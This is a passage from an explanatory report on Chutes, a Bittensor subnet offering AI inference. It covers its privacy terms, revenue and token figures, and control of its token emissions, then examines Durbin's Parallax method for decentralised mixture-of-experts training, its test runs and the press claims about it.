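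Customers must also check that their model runs in a TEE. In June 2026, Agar announced in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* that Chutes had finished moving every active model into TEEs, and in late August Khan still said that every model ran in one. Terms dated 1 November introduced a second category, "Standard Models", which outside companies may run on their own machines, including in Asia. These companies may keep content that their safety systems flag. Automatic routing can send a request to a Standard Model. Chutes' *Private inference* tells developers to check the confidential-computing field in the live catalogue before making any privacy claim.

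The new category also has restrictions of the kind Durbin argued against in 2023. Chutes bars users from generating sexually explicit material with a Standard Model, and the outside company may filter or block requests. Chutes issued these rules as a company, so they are not evidence that Durbin's views have changed.

### From free access to paying customers

Chutes was free for its first months and began charging for some models in April 2025. By then, more than 100,000 people were using it, according to Victor.crypto. Early users kept 200 free requests a day for nearly a year. Chutes withdrew TEE models from that group on 27 February and set 15 March as the end of their remaining free access, according to its *Community Announcement* (2026).

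Subscribers were also expensive to serve. Own Your Mind quotes Chutes as reporting that heavy users were getting 56 to 324 times what they paid for their subscriptions, measured at pay-as-you-go prices. Chutes removed four of the most advanced models from its basic plan.

Usage fell after these changes, but revenue rose from under $10,000 a day to peaks above $20,000, according to Ige A's paraphrase of an interview with Durbin in spring 2026. Revenue then covered about two thirds of operating costs, and emissions covered the rest. The project had no venture capital. The TAO Daily's account of a question session that spring puts usual revenue at $15,000 to $20,000 a day.

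Own Your Mind cites an estimate by the research firm Pine Analytics that Chutes earns $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year from external customers. That is much lower than the $5.5 million to $7.3 million a year that $15,000 to $20,000 a day would come to. Own Your Mind also valued the emissions flowing to Chutes at about $60 million a year, at least 25 times Pine's estimate of revenue.

That multiple is hard to reconcile with revenue covering two thirds of costs, partly because the two figures count different things. The $60 million is the market value of all the TAO directed to the subnet, only some of which pays for GPUs. The company's figure covers "operational costs", which Ige A does not itemise. If $20,000 a day covers two thirds of those costs, they total about $30,000 a day, far less than the $166,000 a day at which Own Your Mind valued the emissions. The two-thirds figure shows that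 the company believed it was approaching break-even, but without published accounts it is unclear how close it would be if emissions stopped.

GPU supply tightened at the same time. When Chutes' usage was at its peak, emissions had let it obtain machines with Nvidia's H200 for about $0.77 an hour. According to The TAO Daily's paraphrase of an update by Durbin, in May 2026 Chutes had about two thirds fewer GPUs than in December, while its revenue had held steady and then grown. The article attributes the cut to scarcer and more expensive GPUs. Lower emissions may also have contributed, since Bittensor halved the amount of TAO it issues each day from 7,200 to 3,600 on 14 December 2025.

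Durbin planned to raise prices, drop unprofitable models, recruit more suppliers and rent private deployments by the hour. By June, Chutes had packed several small image and voice models onto single GPUs and stopped needing GPUs for its validator. It had also added its first machines with Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 processors.

Agar reported that Chutes' revenue reached a record $340,000 per trillion tokens (34 cents per million) on 20 July 2026, against a 90-day average of $282,000. The rise suggests that Chutes was choosing better-paying work, but the measure leaves out costs and can rise while total revenue falls. In March, Pine had estimated that Chutes would need about $1.41 per million tokens to break even without emissions. Costs had changed since then, but revenue per token was still far below that estimate.

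### How many tokens does Chutes serve?

Chutes' best-known usage figure is 160 billion tokens in a day. OpenRouter's published counts of the traffic it sends to Chutes are far lower.

| Date | Tokens per day | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | More than 30 billion | All of Chutes, per Victor.crypto |
| Peak day, undated | About 160 billion | All of Chutes, per The TAO Daily |
| 7 February 2026 | About 42 billion | OpenRouter traffic at its peak, per Own Your Mind |
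| Late March 2026 | 8 to 12 billion | OpenRouter traffic, per Own Your Mind |
| April 2026 | About 6.8 billion | OpenRouter traffic, per Own Your Mind |

Own Your Mind compared 160 billion tokens a day with 6.8 billion and asked Chutes to explain the 24-fold gap. Some of the gap comes from comparing different dates, since the 160 billion figure was for a single day and volume had fallen by May. OpenRouter also counts only the requests that pass through it, which made up about half of Chutes' traffic in April 2025. If that share had held in February 2026, the OpenRouter peak would imply a total of about 84 billion tokens a day. For the total to reach 160 billion, OpenRouter's share would have had to drop to about a quarter, which is possible for a service that was gaining direct customers.

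Revenue provides another rough check on daily token volume. At $282,000 to $340,000 per trillion tokens, daily revenue of $15,000 to $20,000 corresponds to 44 to 71 billion tokens. This estimate combines spring revenue with summer prices, so it could be far off. Still, it suggests that 160 billion is not typical of daily usage in 2026, and that OpenRouter's count misses most of the traffic. Chutes could resolve the uncertainty by publishing daily totals for each source of traffic.

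### Who controls the money?

In April 2026 Covenant AI, which ran other subnets, left Bittensor. Its founder sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, according to The TAO Daily's *Locked Stake & Conviction*, and investors had no warning. Chutes' owner also receives a share of new tokens, so Chutes' customers and investors had reason to ask what would stop the owner from doing the same.

Durbin's answer, in the interview that Ige A paraphrased, was a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that moves funds according to fixed rules. The contract would receive the owner's emissions and distribute them to contributors automatically. Important actions would need several people's approval, and withdrawals would be delayed. This suits Chutes, where a central company coordinates independent groups of contractors. The contract would handle only the owner's share, which is 9% of new tokens by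 Tokenomist's figures, and would not change miners' pay.

Ige A writes that Chutes "is adopting" this, while The TAO Daily's account of the question session lists the contract, the separate keys and the time locks as already in place. *Locked Stake & Conviction* also says Chutes holds tokens worth roughly 37,000 TAO in such a contract. It gives the same amount for Covenant's sale, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. None of the three articles gives the contract's address, which would let readers inspect its rules and balance. Chutes was probably using some version of the contract by spring 2026, but its exact protections remain unconfirmed.

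Bittensor also changed its own rules. Since July 2026, control of a subnet has depended on "conviction", a score that people earn by locking up its tokens. If a holder locks tokens permanently, Bittensor calculates a score that rises towards the locked amount with a time constant of about 43 days:

conviction = locked amount × (1 − e^(−days/43)).

A permanent lock of 1,000 tokens gives a score of about 632 after 43 days and 865 after 86. The default lock frees the tokens gradually, so its score peaks and then falls. Locks credited to the owner's own account count in full immediately, which gives an existing owner a head start over a challenger. Bittensor's *The V439 Upgrade* (2026) describes a later July release that allows smart contracts to lock tokens too. A contract like the one Chutes described could therefore hold the owner's tokens and use them to defend its control of the subnet.

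In August, Chutes proposed also using locked tokens to allocate computing power among service providers. Khan described a federation in which chutes.ai would be one of several providers, each following its own country's laws but sharing the same GPUs. Each provider would get access to computing power in proportion to the tokens it had locked. If one country restricted a model, the provider there would stop serving it and pass its access to a provider elsewhere that could lawfully continue.

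The proposal addresses a limit that Chutes now faces as a company. In the spring, Ige A described its lack of regional restrictions as an advantage over providers such as Amazon. Under the November terms, Chutes screens accounts and payments for sanctions, may use customers' IP addresses to do so, and can block any model in any location.

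## What is Parallax, and what have its experiments shown?

Chutes runs models that other developers have already trained. Parallax, which Durbin has been developing there, is a method for training new models on GPUs in different places, connected only by the internet. *Parallax* (Durbin, 2026), a draft report from June, describes the method and the results of several test runs. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrelated system of the same name, for running trained models on scattered machines rather than training them.

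According to The TAO Daily in May, Chutes aims to produce models that need less computing power, and eventually one that runs on a single H200 and matches much larger open models such as Kimi-K2.6. Chutes does not plan to become a training company.

### Mixture-of-experts models and fast links

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score.

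Durbin's main test model has 16 of these layers, each with 256 experts, and each token uses 16 experts per layer. The model has 20 billion weights but uses about 1.95 billion for any one token.

This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights) also stores its own data. The experts alone therefore need more than 300 GB, so developers spread them over several GPUs. When the router picks an expert on another GPU, the token's data has to travel there and back before the next layer can start.

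Durbin calculates that training a 20B model on four machines would move at least 309 GB this way in every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, four machines sharing the load would take almost three hours to upload the data for each step. Data centres avoid the problem with very fast internal links.

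*Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) had already examined using volunteers' PCs for such training. Parallax's approach is to avoid moving the token data at all.

### How Parallax divides the work

The main machines are called composers. In The TAO Daily's account of a question session, Durbin said a composer holds the full model. In the June design, each composer holds all the shared parts of the model but only 1/C of the experts, where C is the number of composers. It keeps a small stand-in, which Durbin calls a surrogate, for each of the other experts.

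A real expert takes 768 numbers, expands them to 3,072 and reduces them to 768 again. A stand-in does the same with a middle width of 64, which makes it 48 times smaller. One training step then works like this:

1. The composer takes a batch of text. Its router scores all the experts for each token, including those that other composers own.
2. If the router picks an expert that the composer owns, the composer runs it. Otherwise it runs the stand-in. No token data leaves the machine.
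3. The composer adjusts the shared parts and its own experts to improve its predictions. It does not train the stand-ins, and it blocks the training signal from passing through them, so their errors can't spread that way.
4. The composers send changes in the shared parts to a coordinating server, which merges them. In the 20B runs they shared router updates at every step and most other updates less often.
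5. In the background, each owner refits the stand-ins for its experts and sends the new versions to the other composers. The standard recipe does this every five steps.

Only an expert's owner changes it. If two machines each trained a copy of expert 17, one copy might receive mostly code and the other mostly mathematics, and averaging them could erase what each had learned.

The routers also have to use each expert for the same purpose, so they synchronise often. In small tests, routers that synchronised frequently finished with about 96% overlap in their choices of expert, compared with 45% when updates were 128 steps apart.

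Single ownership also has drawbacks. An expert that trains on its composer learns directly only from the text that composer processes, which is about a quarter of the total in a four-composer run. If a composer fails, its experts can't train until a replacement loads a saved copy.

In an optional version, composers pass the expert training to cheaper GPUs, called workers. The composer records the inputs to an expert, x, and the gradient, g, which shows how a change in the expert's output would affect the model's loss. It compresses these records and sends them to a worker, which looks for a change Δθ in the expert's weights θ that minimises

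g · [E(x; θ + Δθ) − E(x; θ)] + (λ/2)‖Δθ‖².

The first term estimates how much the change would affect the loss. The second penalises large changes, because the estimate is reliable only for small ones. Training one expert takes about 75.5 MB of memory, so a gaming graphics card can do it. The composer or owner accepts the result only if it is recent enough and a check confirms that it improves the worker's objective.

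Durbin rejected several simpler designs. Random changes to an expert's weights gave too weak a signal, and old records no longer matched the current model. LoRA-style updates, like those in his earlier work, restricted the experts too much.

### How much computation does it save?

Training an expert costs about three times as much as running it, because working out the corrections takes about twice the computation of the forward run. A composer only runs its stand-ins. Compared with ordinary training, the share of expert computation that remains is

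1/C + (1 − 1/C) × r/(3h),

where r is the middle width of a stand-in (64) and h is that of a real expert (3,072). With four composers this gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 64/9,216, or 25.5%. With eight it gives 13.1%.

Total computation falls by much less, 1.85-fold with four composers, because each composer still runs all the shared parts for every token it handles. Experts make up about 62% of the weights that a token uses. Cutting that part to 25.5% of its former size leaves about 16%, and adding the unchanged 38% brings the total to 54% of the original. Even removing all the expert computation would reduce the total only about 2.6-fold.

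With workers, the first term becomes 1/(3C), because composers then run their own experts without training them. With eight composers, the composers' expert computation falls 20.9-fold, but much of that work has only moved to the workers. Durbin says total computation correspondingly falls 2.43-fold, but this figure also excludes the workers' computation. All these figures come from formulas, and Durbin did not measure whether Parallax trains a model faster.

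### The 20B runs

Durbin trained the 20B model on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and compared two Parallax runs with an ordinary run on four Nvidia B300s. He measured validation loss, a model's average prediction error on text held out of training (lower is better). Because the runs used different batch sizes, he compared them by the number of tokens processed.

| Run | Hardware | Tokens (billions) | Validation loss |
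|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 30,000 steps | Four B300s | 7.9 | 3.1990 (interpolated) |
| Four composers | Four H100s in different places | 7.9 | 3.1896 |
| Baseline, 50,000 steps | Four B300s | 13.1 | 3.1475 |
| Eight composers with workers | L40S and RTX 6000 Ada composers, sixteen RTX 4090 workers | 13.1 | 3.2521 |
| The same run, best result | As above | 15.4 | 3.2104 |

The four-composer run gave the most encouraging result. Its loss was 0.29% lower than the baseline's after the same number of tokens, which is effectively a tie. But the run stopped there while the baseline continued to a loss of 3.1475, so it is unknown whether Parallax would have kept up. In May, The TAO Daily had reported a gap of about 1.5% for a 20B run with one GPU per composer, possibly an earlier stage of the same run.

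The eight-composer run's loss was 3.32% higher than the baseline's at 13.1 billion tokens. Because loss is a logarithm, the gap in perplexity is larger. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, was 25.8 for the eight-composer run and 23.3 for the baseline, a difference of 11%.

Further training helped, but after 15.4 billion tokens the run had still not reached the baseline's loss at 7.9 billion. If it needs more than about twice as many tokens to reach the same quality, the extra training would use up most of the theoretical 2.43-fold saving. The batch size was four times the baseline's, which may explain some of the gap, but Durbin did not test this separately.

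Each result comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. But the eight-composer run shows that a 20B model can keep improving while gaming graphics cards train its experts.

### Smaller tests and the 176B model

Durbin also compared Parallax with ordinary training in six pairs of smaller runs. The gaps ranged from 1.95% in favour of Parallax to 2.65% against it. Where several comparable pairs existed, Durbin reported the one with the smallest gap, which makes these results weaker support for Parallax.

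Using more composers may increase the loss. In small runs with workers, the loss was 4.10 with four composers, 4.13 with eight and 4.29 with sixteen. Durbin proposed letting several composers own each expert, which could reduce noise and protect against failures, but he had not tested this.

The 176B test ran for 135 steps on four machines with B300s. The model started, sent tokens to its experts and synchronised, and its training loss began to fall. Durbin calls this a smoke test, a brief check that the system starts properly, and makes no claim about the quality of a finished model. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor described a test, probably the same one, as a successful demonstration of decentralised training at that size, but this is true only of the launch.

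### The July results and the press claims

On 8 July, Chutes announced a result for a different kind of model, a recurrent one, which keeps a running memory of the text so far, so its memory use does not grow with every token. Agar (2026), in *A recurrent model trained decentralized*, reported that Durbin had trained a recurrent model called a Gated DeltaNet across separate GPUs without making them stop to synchronise. The model's loss was within 0.6% of a centralised baseline after the same number of steps.

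The model had no experts, so the result applies to how machines share updates, not to Parallax's stand-ins. Agar gives no model size, GPU count or token count. In the June report, Durbin warned that comparing runs by step is misleading when they process different numbers of tokens per step, and it's unclear from the July announcement whether these runs processed the same number.

Agar also argues that recurrent models are the hardest case, so easier designs should work too. This is doubtful, because the difficulty here is keeping the weights on different machines in agreement, while the steps that depend on one another in a recurrent model lie within a single text, which one machine can process.

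Later that month, Durbin publicly demonstrated training a 20B model for under $10 an hour. According to Agar, the run used eight rented machines on two continents, each with one L40S, plus a few consumer graphics cards. Each step took about six seconds. Chutes said the run was not an official benchmark. Agar doesn't give the batch size or the length of the run, both of which are needed to work out the cost of a finished model. If the batch size matched that of June's eight-composer run, repeating that run's 15,200 steps would take about 25 hours and cost about $250.

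Some of the press coverage went further than Durbin's report. The TAO Daily's *Parallax Says Data Centers Are Optional Now* made several claims that the report does not support:

- **"82% less hardware" on the same timeline.** The figure appears nowhere in the report, which also contains no measured training times.
- **Gaming PCs, Mac minis and MacBooks.** The workers in the 20B run were gaming cards, but the composers used data-centre and workstation GPUs. Durbin reports no test on a Mac.
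- **No machine sees the data.** Composers process the training text directly. Workers receive numerical records instead of text, but Durbin claims no formal privacy guarantee.

A second article, the TAO Daily's *Chutes (SN64) Releases Parallax, a New Blueprint for Decentralized MoE Training*, reports the losses and most of the limits accurately. It also says that workers don't know which layer they are training, although Durbin's design labels every record with its layer. Durbin ran these tests with managed workers. Letting anonymous miners join, as Chutes does for its main service, would require checks that the report leaves to future work.

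In August, Durbin estimated that Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, could do about ten times as much training per watt as a conventional GPU rig. Khan said the estimate came from design calculations and that nothing had yet been measured on the machine.

No outside group appears to have repeated Durbin's experiments. The closest independent work is *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents SPES, a method that also has each machine train only some of the experts to save memory. The paper supports the general idea but doesn't test Parallax.

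### How far could such training scale?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Durbin's runs are smaller still. The 20B baseline took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token. INTELLECT-1, a 10B model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, took about 400 times as many.

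Epoch AI expected developers to overcome slow links, and saw the supply of computing power as the harder limit. Internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the largest models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought the networks might be able to grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and concluded they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

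Parallax could help with supply by making smaller GPUs useful, but someone still has to provide and pay for enough GPUs. Adding machines also tends to reduce quality. Epoch AI estimated that with DiLoCo, the method Parallax adapts to synchronise its shared parts, going from one machine to eight reduces quality as much as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 machines would need six times as much computation as a centralised run to reach the same quality.

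Training spread across the internet matters for regulation even though it is well behind the largest models. Many proposals depend on governments finding large training runs in large data centres, and Epoch AI points out that a distributed run could go undetected.

### "The destroyer of moats"

When The TAO Daily asked what wild success would look like, Durbin replied, "Parallax aims to be the destroyer of moats." A moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, such as a large AI company's data centres. Durbin worries that if a few companies own all the intelligence, they will decide who may use it. Durbin also argued that people who use a free AI service strengthen its owner, because their questions and corrections become training data.

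The worry is similar to Durbin's complaint in the Airoboros README, but Airoboros and Bagel still started from other companies' base models. Parallax is an attempt to train the base model too. The TAO Daily also counts large companies' private data as part of the same moat, and Parallax does not give its users that data.
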